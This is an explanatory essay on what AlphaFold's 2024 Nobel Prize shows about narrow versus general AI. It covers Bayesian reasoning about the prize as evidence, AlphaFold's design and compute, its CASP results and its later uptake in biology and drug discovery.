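A Nobel Prize recognizes past work. The statutes forbid an award unless "experience or expert scrutiny" has shown that the work is of outstanding importance, so the prize is a fairly reliable sign that a discovery is real and matters. The committee doesn't need an opinion on what the same methods or laboratory will do next.

The statutes also limit each prize to three people. Nobel's will provided for one person in each science, but the rules soon allowed sharing, and Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman shared the physics prize as early as 1902, according to Scientific American. Cristianini objects that modern papers can have 30 authors and that several teams may contribute to a discovery. The limit leaves out most of the AlphaFold team and everyone who measured the proteins the model was trained on. With only two men named for AlphaFold, it is easy to give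 Hassabis's ambitions too much of the credit.

A Nobel Prize can't show how often an approach works, because failed projects don't win prizes. If researchers tried to build something like AlphaFold in 20 other fields and failed in 19 of them, the Academy would honour only the one success.

Finally, prizes usually come late. According to *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014), 61 percent of physics prizes before 1940 came within ten years of the discovery, while after 1985 about 60 percent came more than 20 years after it. *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature* (2025) gives average delays of 18.2 years for physics and 16.0 for chemistry, in a sample that includes many early prizes. The work honoured in 2024 was on both sides of these averages:

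| Honoured work | Year of the work | Years until the 2024 prize | Average for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network | 1982 | 42 | 18.2 |
| Boltzmann machine | 1985 | 39 | 18.2 |
| Top7, Baker's designed protein | 2003 | 21 | 16.0 |
| AlphaFold | 2020 | 4 | 16.0 |

Nobel Prizes usually come long after the work they recognize. AlphaFold's came so soon that Philip Ball had ruled it out as too early. General-purpose chatbots had been in wide use for only two years, so even if one had made a great discovery on its first day, a prize by 2024 would have been extraordinarily fast. AlphaFold's win and the lack of a prize for a chatbot therefore don't show that narrow AI is better for science.

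### An example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. In its odds form, with H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence, it is

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the hypothesis H is true, and P(E | not H) is the probability of seeing it if H is false. The evidence supports H only to the extent that P(E | H) is larger than P(E | not H).

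Suppose, for illustration, that a Nobel Prize for a narrow AI system has a probability of 0.9 if narrow tools are enough for most of the benefits of AI, and 0.6 if they are not. Nobody has measured the real probabilities. With these numbers, the prize is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if the claim about narrow tools is true. Someone who gave that claim even odds before the prize should then give it odds of 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 1.5 / 2.5, or 60 percent.

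The result depends on the gap between the two probabilities, and it shrinks as they approach each other:

| P(prize if narrow tools are enough) | P(prize if they are not) | Ratio | Probability of H, starting from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 60 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 56 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 53 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 50 percent |

The lower rows are probably more realistic. Even if narrow tools can't provide most of the benefits, they can still have a few major successes, and one is enough for a prize. Hassabis expects general systems to take over eventually, but he still thought a specialised system was right for proteins.

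The problem is worse because prizes don't record failed attempts. Suppose that researchers make 50 serious attempts to solve scientific problems with narrow AI, and that any success would be good enough for a prize. Each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success if H is true and a 5 percent chance if it is false. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent, if H is true and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3 percent, if it is false. The first chance is only 1.08 times the second, even though each attempt is twice as likely to succeed if H is true. Someone who gave H a 50 percent chance should therefore raise it to only 52 percent after learning that at least one attempt won a prize.

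Now suppose someone checks all 50 attempts and finds exactly five successes. The ratio becomes (0.10/0.05)⁵ × (0.90/0.95)⁴⁵, which is about 2.8, and the probability of H rises to 74 percent. A full list of attempts, including the failures, would be much more informative than a prize for the best one.

Supporters of the general-AI laboratories have the same difficulty, because they too are arguing from a single success.

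### What the award adds to AlphaFold's record

AlphaFold was well known before October 2024. More than two million people in 190 countries had used it, by the Nobel committee's count, which Axios reported. Anyone who wanted to know whether a narrow system could do important science already had the answer. The calculation should therefore treat the record and the award separately:

odds after both = odds before × ratio for the record × ratio for the award, given the record

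Suppose the whole likelihood ratio of 1.5 comes from the record. A well-informed person who started at 50 percent would have reached 60 percent before the announcement. The committee judged the same record, and whether narrow tools are enough in other fields should have made almost no difference to its decision. The ratio for the award is therefore close to 1, and the person should stay at about 60 percent. Someone who applied the 1.5 once for the record and again for the award would get a ratio of 2.25 and a probability of 69 percent, which is nine points higher because it counts one achievement twice.

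The award was more informative for people who hadn't followed the biology. They learned from it that experts had examined AlphaFold and found it important, and they could reasonably change their minds that day. But the prize was only a substitute for a record they hadn't seen. Once they read about what AlphaFold can and can't do, they should rely on that instead of the prize.

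## What AlphaFold owed to a laboratory seeking general AI

Supporters of the general-AI laboratories believe that DeepMind's research towards AGI made AlphaFold possible. Tegmark's comparison with cloning and vaccines works only if people could have had AlphaFold without that research. Much of the evidence on this question is public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains the program in enough detail for other scientists to rebuild it, and the CASP contest results show how far other groups had got by the same dates.

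### How AlphaFold gets from a sequence to a shape

A user gives AlphaFold a sequence of amino acids. Before the neural network starts, ordinary search programs look through public databases for similar sequences from other organisms and line them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. Each row is a protein and each column is a position in the chain. The programs also search the PDB for measured structures of related proteins, called templates, and add a few if they find any.

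The alignment contains clues to the protein's shape. Suppose positions 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 20 may break the protein unless position 75 changes too, so over millions of years the two tend to change together. Columns that vary together therefore often belong to amino acids that are close in space. According to *Starting at Go*, the field turned to such statistical clues around 2010, when it was becoming clear that physics alone wouldn't give atomic accuracy.

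Most of the neural network is the Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks run in sequence. It works on two arrays of numbers. One is a processed version of the alignment. The other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain (90,000 entries for a protein of 300) and comes to represent the relative position of the two. Every block updates both arrays and passes information between them, mostly by attention, a method in which the network calculates from the data how much each item should influence the others.

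The pair entries have to be consistent. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 ångströms from C, then A and C can be at most 11 ångströms apart. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) A set of distances that breaks this rule can't describe any object in space. AlphaFold's designers wired the network to update the entry for A and C from the entries for A and B and for B and C. They left it to learn from the data how to use those entries, instead of programming the rule in.

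The structure module then converts the pair entries into positions. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid triangle of backbone atoms and starts with all the triangles at the same point, facing the same way. It moves and rotates every triangle in each of eight rounds. It doesn't force neighbours in the chain to stay attached, so all parts of the protein can move at once. In Machine Learning Street Talk's interview *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), Jumper contrasted this with DeepMind's first AlphaFold (2018), which had to twist the chain like a robot arm with about 900 joints.

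For training, the team needed a measure of how wrong a predicted shape is. They chose one that looks at the protein from the position of each amino acid in turn:

error = average over all amino acids k and atoms i of min(‖p_ik − q_ik‖, c)

Here p_ik is the predicted position of atom i as seen from amino acid k, q_ik is its true position as seen from there, and c is a cap that stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total. A prediction can't score well if it gets the overall outline right but the local details wrong. Jumper thinks this measure was one of the early breakthroughs.

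AlphaFold runs each protein through its 48 blocks four times, feeding the output of one pass into the next, a process called recycling. Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show the predicted shape after each of the 192 steps. For some proteins, the network reached the final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the pieces until nearly the end.

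AlphaFold also estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how accurate its prediction is around each amino acid. In a test on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data, these estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy, so they help biologists tell which predictions to distrust. Finally, a conventional physics program removes small clashes between atoms, though this doesn't make the structure more accurate.

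### The training data and the computation

The team trained AlphaFold on PDB structures released by the end of April 2018. Jumper says about 140,000 were available. They also hid parts of the alignments and trained the network to fill them in, a technique from BERT, a Google language model.

The team then used AlphaFold's own predictions as extra training examples. An initial version predicted the shapes of 355,993 sequences, and the team kept the high-confidence ones. They trained the same design again from scratch, drawing 75 percent of the examples from these predictions and 25 percent from the PDB. The new network could learn from the earlier version's predictions because the team gave it cropped chains and thinner alignments, so it had to reach the same answers from less information. It became considerably more accurate.

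Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. At full speed each core can do roughly 6 × 10¹³ operations a second, which gives an upper limit of

128 cores × 6 × 10¹³ operations per second × 950,000 seconds ≈ 7 × 10²¹ operations

Chips rarely run at full speed, and at a third of it the total would be about 2.4 × 10²¹. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³. One training run of AlphaFold therefore used at most a fortieth as much computation as GPT-3, and probably less than a hundredth. The team needed an initial version and five final ones, but even six full runs at top speed would come to only about a seventh of GPT-3. (Aguirre's comparison with GPT-4 implies 2 × 10²⁰ operations for AlphaFold. That looks too low, because the chips would have been running at under 3 percent of full speed.)

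Biology models stayed small compared with language models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that the largest protein model of 2023 was roughly the same scale as GPT-3, from three years earlier.

The final training run used only a small part of the project's computing, however. In *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, a 2025 talk to start-up founders, Jumper said that academic groups could manage a run of this size, and that the real cost was in "ideas that didn't work". Nobody outside DeepMind knows how much computation those ideas took.

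### The result at CASP14

The main score at CASP14, the 2020 contest, was GDT, the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had competed in the previous contest, explained in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that random predictions score around 20 and that scores climb above 90 only when the small details are right. AlphaFold's median was 92.4, and it had the best prediction for 88 of the 97 targets.

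AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. *Protein Structure Prediction* shows where the lead was largest, using the TM-score, a measure of similarity on which 1 is a perfect match.

| Targets | Number | AlphaFold | Baker's group | Zhang's server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with a template | 22 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
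| Hard, with a template | 28 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Borderline | 14 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| No usable template | 23 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| All | 87 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

AlphaFold did as well on proteins with no usable template as David Baker's group did on the easiest proteins. The contest ranked groups by adding up how far each one stood above the average on each target. AlphaFold scored 244.0 and its closest competitor 92.1, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*.

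AlphaFold's competitors were also improving. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes AlphaFold's lead as coming on top of "major improvements from other groups".

### Marcus's claim that AlphaFold is neurosymbolic

Marcus called the chemistry award the first Nobel Prize for neurosymbolic AI because of AlphaFold's design. Many researchers try to build "end-to-end" systems, in which one network learns from data every step between the raw input and the final answer. Marcus argued that AlphaFold's network is instead embedded in a good deal of classical symbolic machinery for searching and for combining information. He thought the field should learn from this and look beyond large language models, which in his view had not robustly solved any particular problem.

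Marcus is right about the search programs. People wrote them to follow explicit procedures, and AlphaFold needs the sequences they find. Its accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. When the team removed two large databases, which included many sequences gathered from places like soil and seawater, the average CASP14 score fell by 6.1 GDT points.

From the sequence alignment onwards, AlphaFold is an end-to-end system, as Jumper and colleagues describe it. One network predicts the positions of the atoms from the alignment, and training adjusts all its parts together. No symbolic program comes in between, and the physics program that runs afterwards doesn't improve the accuracy. The team also left out rules that a more traditional program would have included, such as a formula for scoring hydrogen bonds, yet AlphaFold builds those bonds well.

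The first AlphaFold fits Marcus's description much better. Its network predicted the distances between amino acids, and a separate program then folded the chain using those predictions and a traditional physics formula. DeepMind replaced this with a network that did the whole job, and accuracy rose by about 30 GDT points. Many other things also changed, so the rise doesn't prove that end-to-end learning is better, but it weakens the case for crediting AlphaFold's success to its symbolic parts.

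A weaker version of Marcus's argument, that knowledge of the particular problem mattered a great deal, holds up well. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that AlphaFold was "the opposite" of the bitter lesson, as people usually apply it. The bitter lesson is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods with more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. AlphaFold's designers couldn't wait for more data, because experimenters add only about 12,000 structures to the PDB each year, so they built what they knew about proteins into the network's architecture. This counts against the idea that a generic network would have been enough in 2020. It doesn't show how good language models can become, since AlphaFold wasn't competing with one.

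### Where the ingredients came from

The table sorts AlphaFold's main ingredients by origin. "Rivals" means the other groups preparing for CASP14.

| Ingredient | Origin | Could rivals use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measured structures | Experimental biologists, through the PDB | Yes |
| Protein sequences | Public databases built by governments and academics | Yes |
| Search programs and co-evolution | Academic bioinformatics | Yes |
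| Attention and learning from hidden text | Research on language by academics (2014) and Google (2017 and 2018) | Yes |
| Learning from one's own predictions | Research on image recognition | Yes |
| Triangle updates, the structure module and the error measure | The AlphaFold team | No |
| Chips and engineers for a great many experiments | Google and DeepMind | Not on this scale |

Public science supplied all the data. One of the sequence databases was custom-made, but the team released it and several other CASP groups used it. Epoch AI credits that database to two academics, Martin Steinegger and Johannes Söding. Neural networks weren't new to the field either. In 1988, Terrence Sejnowski, who invented the Boltzmann machine with Hinton, used a neural network to predict local features of protein structure.

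Much of the specialist knowledge also came from outside DeepMind. Jumper trained as a physicist, left a doctorate, and went to work for a company that simulated how proteins move, using chips it had designed for the purpose. When he returned to graduate school to study biophysics, he no longer had those chips, so he turned to machine learning to work on the same problems with less computing power. He brought his expertise in both protein simulation and machine learning to DeepMind. He came up with the idea of giving each amino acid its own frame of reference by thinking about which parts of a protein are rigid.

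AlphaFold's general methods came from AI research, but mostly not from DeepMind's work on games. DeepMind was famous for reinforcement learning and for programs that search through possible moves. AlphaFold instead learned from examples with known answers, and its network improves one shape step by step without a separate search through alternatives. Attention, one of the general methods AlphaFold used, came from academic research on machine translation in 2014, and Google researchers built the transformer around it in 2017. Both groups published their methods, so a university could have used them too.

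AlphaFold has some links to DeepMind's work on games. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Oriol Vinyals, who led the work on the computer game StarCraft, are among the paper's 34 authors, though the author list doesn't show what either contributed. AlQuraishi also noticed that the first AlphaFold, which predicted a range of probabilities for each distance, resembled a DeepMind paper that did something similar in reinforcement learning, but he didn't know whether that paper had any influence. Hassabis's statement that the techniques were ready after Go is therefore hard to confirm from AlphaFold's design. The claim is much more plausible if he meant that DeepMind had the people, the tools and the confidence by then.

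### What DeepMind's own research was worth

Every team had the same data, so data can't explain why AlphaFold won. Jumper says both versions of AlphaFold trained on the same structures, so data can't explain DeepMind's progress between the two contests either. AlQuraishi's laboratory later trained the 2020 design on 1 percent of the data and found it at least as accurate as the 2018 program. Jumper concludes that the team's research helped as much as having a hundred times as much data would have.

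No single idea accounts for the 30 points that separate the two versions of AlphaFold. The team lost only two or three of those points when it removed the part of the network responsible for equivariance, the property that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way, although outsiders gave equivariance much of the credit. The team lost far more when it also removed recycling. A reviewer of the paper wrote that it contained six or seven papers' worth of ideas.

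Finding such ideas takes a lot of experiments. Jumper said that a very successful machine learning researcher is wrong nine times out of ten. In one test, somebody deleted the network's convolutional layers, a standard component of image recognition, without replacing them, and the predictions got better. A university group could have had the same idea, but it would have been less able to test so many others. The ability to run so many experiments is the clearest advantage DeepMind got from Google's money, and it would help with any hard problem in machine learning, whether or not the researchers wanted to build AGI.

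### How far other groups had got without AlphaFold's ideas

The best evidence about what would have happened without DeepMind predates its publication of the 2020 design. *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi's account of the 2018 contest, describes the first AlphaFold as building on about seven years of work by academic groups. Jinbo Xu, an academic rival, had independently thought of predicting distances and published the idea a few weeks before the results. Yang Zhang's group came second with older predictions and a better folding program. AlQuraishi thought that without DeepMind, the field might have moved towards combining Xu's approach with Zhang's.

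He estimated that DeepMind's entry made almost twice the usual progress between contests. Since CASP is held every two years, this put DeepMind roughly two years ahead in 2018. He attributed about half of the improvement to simple ideas and half to engineering, and expected academic groups to catch up fairly soon.

In 2020 the lead was much larger. AlQuraishi had thought in 2018 that median scores above 90 wouldn't come until the late 2020s, but DeepMind reached 92.4 in two years. This suggests a lead of several years, perhaps as many as eight. But his forecast doesn't reliably show how long the field would have taken without DeepMind, because he made it after seeing the first AlphaFold and expected the company to go on competing. Rivals had also learned from DeepMind's talks in 2018, which gave enough detail for many groups to reproduce the results. Without those talks, the second-place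 score in 2020 might have been lower.

On the other hand, some of the main ideas behind the 2020 design were already appearing elsewhere. AlQuraishi and a group that included John Ingraham had each built an end-to-end model by 2019, though neither model was competitive, partly because both were given less evolutionary information. Claudio Mirabello and Björn Wallner, two Swedish academics, had fed raw alignments into a neural network in 2019. In early 2021 a group that included researchers at Facebook, now Meta, published a model that applied attention to alignments, work that Jumper and colleagues call independent. Somebody would probably have combined these ideas, but it could easily have taken until the middle or late 2020s, and the first attempt might have been less accurate.

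### Why later programs can't show independence

Other groups soon had programs of similar quality, but the best-known ones came after DeepMind had shown how to build one, so they don't prove that AlphaFold was about to happen anyway.

Baker's university group built RoseTTAFold after hearing DeepMind present its results in late 2020, and published it in July 2021, at the same time as the AlphaFold paper. RoseTTAFold approached AlphaFold's accuracy but didn't match it. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* puts the two in the same family because both work on an alignment and on pairs of amino acids together. DeepMind's presentation gave away very little, and AlQuraishi complained that it "barely resembled a methods talk". Baker's group therefore had to work out most of the details itself, which took about seven months. This is good evidence that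 a university had the skill and computing power to get close once it knew roughly what to try. The group had been far behind a few months earlier, so it had mainly lacked the ideas and the knowledge that they would work.

OpenFold is a deliberate reconstruction of AlphaFold, which DeepMind had released without the code for training it. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleFold*, call OpenFold the first public version that anyone could train. According to *OpenProteinSet* (2023), it averaged 73.8 GDT points on 90 targets from the 2022 contest, against 74.6 for AlphaFold, a negligible difference. The OpenFold team, which used 44 graphics processors, found it too expensive to repeat the whole procedure, so it took the predictions for the extra training examples from AlphaFold. OpenFold therefore confirms that the published method works, but it depends on AlphaFold for its design and part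 of its data.

Meta's ESMFold, from 2022, looks more independent. It replaces the alignment with a protein language model, a network that learns from millions of sequences by filling in hidden amino acids. This general method, taken from text, removes the search programs that Marcus considered important. However, the part of ESMFold that produces the shape follows AlphaFold's design, and Meta trained it partly on structures that AlphaFold had predicted. Protein language models also take more computation to train. The largest use about ten times as much as the largest specialised models, according to Epoch AI.

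Later contests have the same problem. At CASP15 in 2022, more than 60 groups produced good models of protein complexes, and *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* attributes the improvement to the wide use of AlphaFold and similar methods. At CASP16 in 2024, one academic laboratory took the top three places for single proteins, helped by its successful use of AlphaFold 3, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*. Universities could improve on DeepMind's work once they had it, but these results don't show whether they could have done as well without it.

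### General-AI laboratories and general AI

The record supports the claim that AlphaFold arrived years earlier because of DeepMind. It is harder to say how much DeepMind's goal of building AGI contributed.

Money and an interest in proteins clearly weren't enough. Large drug companies had both, and none of them produced anything like AlphaFold. Jumper's former employer, D. E. Shaw Research, is an even better comparison. It had protein specialists, patience and its own supercomputers, but no plan to build AGI. It worked on simulating physics, mostly to study how proteins move, so its aim wasn't quite the same. Still, it is about the closest real example of the founder imagined earlier, who shares Hassabis's interest in science but not his goal of building AGI.

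DeepMind also had a large group of neural network experts who expected learning from data to work on problems where other methods had failed. Hassabis had recruited them to build AGI, and Google paid for them. The goal of AGI probably helped by bringing together people whom a company interested only in biology would have had little reason to hire before 2018, when the first AlphaFold showed what they could do.

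Another institution could have assembled such a group for a reason other than building general AI, and that reason has been obvious since 2020. DeepMind's goal may have mattered most before then, when few people outside AI believed the methods would work.

Wanting to build AGI does not by itself lead a laboratory to do science like AlphaFold. OpenAI had the same goal, and its best-known product of 2020 was GPT-3. DeepMind chose to give a small team years to work on one problem in biology.

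None of this is evidence about general AI itself. DeepMind had no general system in 2020 to design AlphaFold or help train it, and its researchers succeeded by making their network more specialised. Supporters of the laboratories can fairly cite AlphaFold as something people achieved while trying to build AGI, but not as an early sample of what AGI would do.

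## Whether AlphaFold's success carries over to other problems and to medicine

AlphaFold could be the first of many narrow systems that solve hard scientific problems, or proteins could have been a problem unusually well suited to AI. Tegmark and Aguirre's strong claim, that people can have nearly all the benefits of AI without AGI, depends on the first possibility being closer to the truth. Medicine is the most important test because both sides of the debate about AGI promise cures.

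### Which problems suit a system like AlphaFold

When Hassabis and Manyika discussed in *Daedalus* how DeepMind chooses scientific problems, Hassabis repeated the three conditions from his Nobel lecture: an enormous space of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear objective, such as winning a game or minimizing the energy of a physical system. Among problems that meet these conditions, he prefers those whose solution would open new branches of research. The table applies the conditions to protein structure, weather forecasting (which Hassabis considers suitable) and predicting whether a new drug will work.

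| Problem | Enormous space | Data or simulator | Clear objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a protein | Yes: about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, by Hassabis's estimate | Yes: about 150,000 measured structures | Yes: distance from the measured shape |
| Next week's weather | Yes: possible states of the atmosphere | Yes: decades of measurements, and good simulators | Yes: difference from the actual weather |
| Whether a drug will work in patients | Yes: possible molecules, and differences between patients | Mostly no | Partly: the result can take years to measure |

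Weather forecasting probably meets the conditions even better than protein structure prediction did. Meteorologists have decades of measurements from around the world and simulators that solve the equations for moving air and heat. They can also score a forecast within days, whereas CASP runs only every two years.

Predicting whether a drug will work is much harder. Animal experiments supply plenty of data, but the data can mislead. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, the physician Emilia Javorsky said that more than 90 percent of the treatments that cure cancer in mice do nothing useful for people. Nobody can simulate a patient, either. Hassabis has wanted to build a simulated cell for over twenty years, and he told Manyika that the next steps might be to simulate a single chain of reactions inside a cell and then a whole yeast cell. Simulating a yeast cell would be a great achievement,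 but it would still be far from simulating a person with cancer.

Some smaller problems in medicine pass the test. For example, chemists have published millions of measurements of how strongly molecules bind to proteins. Javorsky gave two more examples: predicting whether a compound will be toxic, using large libraries of compounds with known effects, and finding breast cancer in X-rays, using images radiologists have already labelled. Narrow systems can therefore help with many steps on the way to a cure, even though no system can yet predict the last step.

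A problem that lacks the data for an approach like AlphaFold's today could become suitable if somebody collects it, but this can be very expensive. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2026), puts the cost of measuring one protein structure at around $100,000 or more and counts about 130,000 different structures in the public archive. At that price, the archive cost at least $13 billion, most of it spent before anyone knew the data would be used to train a neural network.

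AlphaFold is therefore good evidence for narrow AI in fields that meet the conditions, or could meet them at an acceptable cost. The strong claim depends on what share of AI's promised benefits lies in such fields, and nobody has worked that out.

### How much biologists use AlphaFold

In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said that over 3 million researchers use AlphaFold "every day". This is more likely to be the total number of people who have ever used it, which the Nobel committee put at about 2 million in 2024.

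Google DeepMind (2025) reported that more than 35,000 papers cite AlphaFold and more than 200,000 include elements of it in their methods. The second figure matches an estimate by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) in *AI in Science*, who counted indirect as well as direct citations. They found that nearly 41,000 papers cite AlphaFold's main publications directly, and that about 68 percent of these, or roughly 28,000, cite them for their methods. Most of the 200,000 must therefore cite AlphaFold only indirectly, through other papers.

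Ampudia Vicente and Richardson wrote their study for the Innovation Growth Lab, which describes it as independent and acknowledges support from Google DeepMind. They analysed 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. They compared ordinary structural biology (the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules) with work that built on AlphaFold and, separately, with work that built on other recent advances in the field. When comparing individual researchers, they also matched people with similar earlier careers. The table gives the differences between AlphaFold-based work and ordinary structural biology.

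| Outcome | Papers | Researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of publications | | 2.5% more | 5.1% more (barely significant) |
| Citations | 28.9% more | 8% more | 10.4% more |
| Work related to disease | No increase | 9.3% more likely | 5.0% more likely |
| Citations in clinical articles | About twice as likely | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted new experimental structures at a 45 to 49 percent higher rate, and those structures tended to be less like known ones. Patents were 22.6 to 34.2 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold-related work, but other recent advances had similar effects. The Innovation Growth Lab calls the impact on applied innovation "only a moderate and mixed" one.

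Google DeepMind's description of the study gives the clinical figure for papers, twice as likely, but not the result for researchers, who saw no clear change. Perhaps these researchers would have done clinically useful work anyway, and some of it now cites AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson think the numbers may be too small to detect an effect. They also warn that they can't establish causes, because well-funded and ambitious researchers may have been the first to take up AlphaFold.

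### A natural experiment with proteins

Hill and Stein avoided part of this problem by comparing proteins instead of people. When DeepMind released its first large set of predictions in July 2021, only about 8 percent of the proteins in a well-studied collection of 570,000 already had a measured structure. A prediction added little for those proteins, but for the rest, AlphaFold supplied a structure that nobody had known. If AlphaFold changed what biologists work on, research should have shifted towards the second group after 2021.

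Hill and Stein counted papers about each protein from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers that mainly reported a structure. Proteins with measured structures had always attracted far more papers, so they compared rates of growth:

relative change = (unsolved after / unsolved before) ÷ (solved after / solved before) − 1

After AlphaFold, research on proteins whose structures had been unsolved rose by an average of 16 to 25 percent relative to research on solved ones, and the difference reached 35 to 40 percent by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before AlphaFold. In 2024, papers about the unsolved proteins were also about 50 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold's main publications, which is some evidence that AlphaFold caused the shift.

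One of the newly popular proteins was Tmem81. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years studying how sperm and egg cells join in zebrafish, and knew that a protein on the egg called Bouncer was essential. AlphaFold's predictions suggested that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a group that recognises Bouncer. Experiments by Pauli's team confirmed this.

A relative rise doesn't mean that biologists did more research overall. Suppose that papers on solved proteins fell from 1,000 a year to 900, while papers on unsolved ones rose from 500 to 540. The formula gives 1.08 / 0.90 − 1, or a 20 percent relative rise, although the total fell from 1,500 to 1,440. Hill and Stein's result is good evidence that AlphaFold changed the direction of research, but much weaker evidence about its effect on the speed of research. The change in direction is valuable if biologists had been neglecting important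 proteins.

Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research. In a public database of experiments that test whether possible drugs bind to a protein, they saw no significant rise for unsolved proteins in the first three years. Their estimate is uncertain, since only 1 percent of the proteins had any such experiments and drug companies keep many of their results private. They suggest that knowing a protein's shape isn't enough, because a company also needs to know what the protein does and whether it causes a disease, and biologists are still finding that out. They think this is more likely than the explanation that biologists had already measured the proteins that matter for drugs. They cite an estimate that drugs could target as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 percent of these.

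Experimental work on structures continued at about the same pace as before. This is hard to reconcile with the 45 percent increase that Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found among AlphaFold's users. If those users had produced a third of all structures, and AlphaFold had made them 45 percent more productive, the total should have risen by about 15 percent. Either other researchers produced less, or many of the users would have been unusually productive anyway. According to both studies, however, AlphaFold hasn't replaced experiments. In the most common experimental method, researchers work out a structure from X-ray data by starting with a similar known structure. When no similar protein has been measured, they now often start with an AlphaFold prediction.

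*The Impact of Research Data Infrastructures*, a peer-reviewed article by Romasanta, Wareham and Pujol Priego (2025), examines who uses AlphaFold's free database. According to ATTRACT, a European research initiative, it compares 659 papers that cite only the database with 659 that cite only the original AlphaFold paper. The papers citing the database dealt more with drug discovery and disease, while those citing the original paper dealt more with algorithms. This suggests that giving away the predictions helped biologists who would never have run the program themselves, though citations don't measure how much it helped.

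### What AlphaFold predicts poorly

One reason to continue experiments is that AlphaFold's predictions contain errors even where their confidence scores are high. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted structures with measured ones, in which about 10 percent of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were significantly out of position.

Another reason is that AlphaFold usually predicts one default shape, but a protein may change shape when it binds to a drug or another protein, or when the acidity changes. Experimenters can choose the conditions and measure the shape the protein takes under them. Drug designers often need to know what the protein looks like with their molecule attached.

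AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. It is much less reliable on cases unlike its training data. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reports that, in the least familiar test cases, AlphaFold 3 put a small molecule in the right position only about a quarter of the time. IsoDDE, a newer Isomorphic system, did so about half the time, though its advantage was smaller on familiar cases.

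Two years of specialised work doubled the success rate on a hard problem, which is encouraging for narrow AI. But these systems depend heavily on their data. They make the most mistakes on molecules unlike any that chemists have measured, and a completely new kind of drug may well be one of those.

### The medical record in late 2026

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). AlphaFold therefore has no FDA-approved drug to its credit. Two drugs that people often describe as AI successes come close, but neither is clearly a success for AlphaFold.

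The first is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis that the FDA should rule on in early 2027. In two large trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug by combining physics simulations with machine learning, and targeted a protein that researchers already knew about. Nimbus's head of research has said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The company identified the compound in 2020, before biologists could use AlphaFold.

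The second is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's pill for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used generative AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo. A larger trial began in September 2026, with results due around October 2029.

Isomorphic Labs is the best test of whether AlphaFold itself will lead to medicines, because Hassabis founded it in 2021 for that purpose. It has raised $7.7 billion, including $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reports that these were the two largest investments in biotechnology that year. The company also has agreements with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson.

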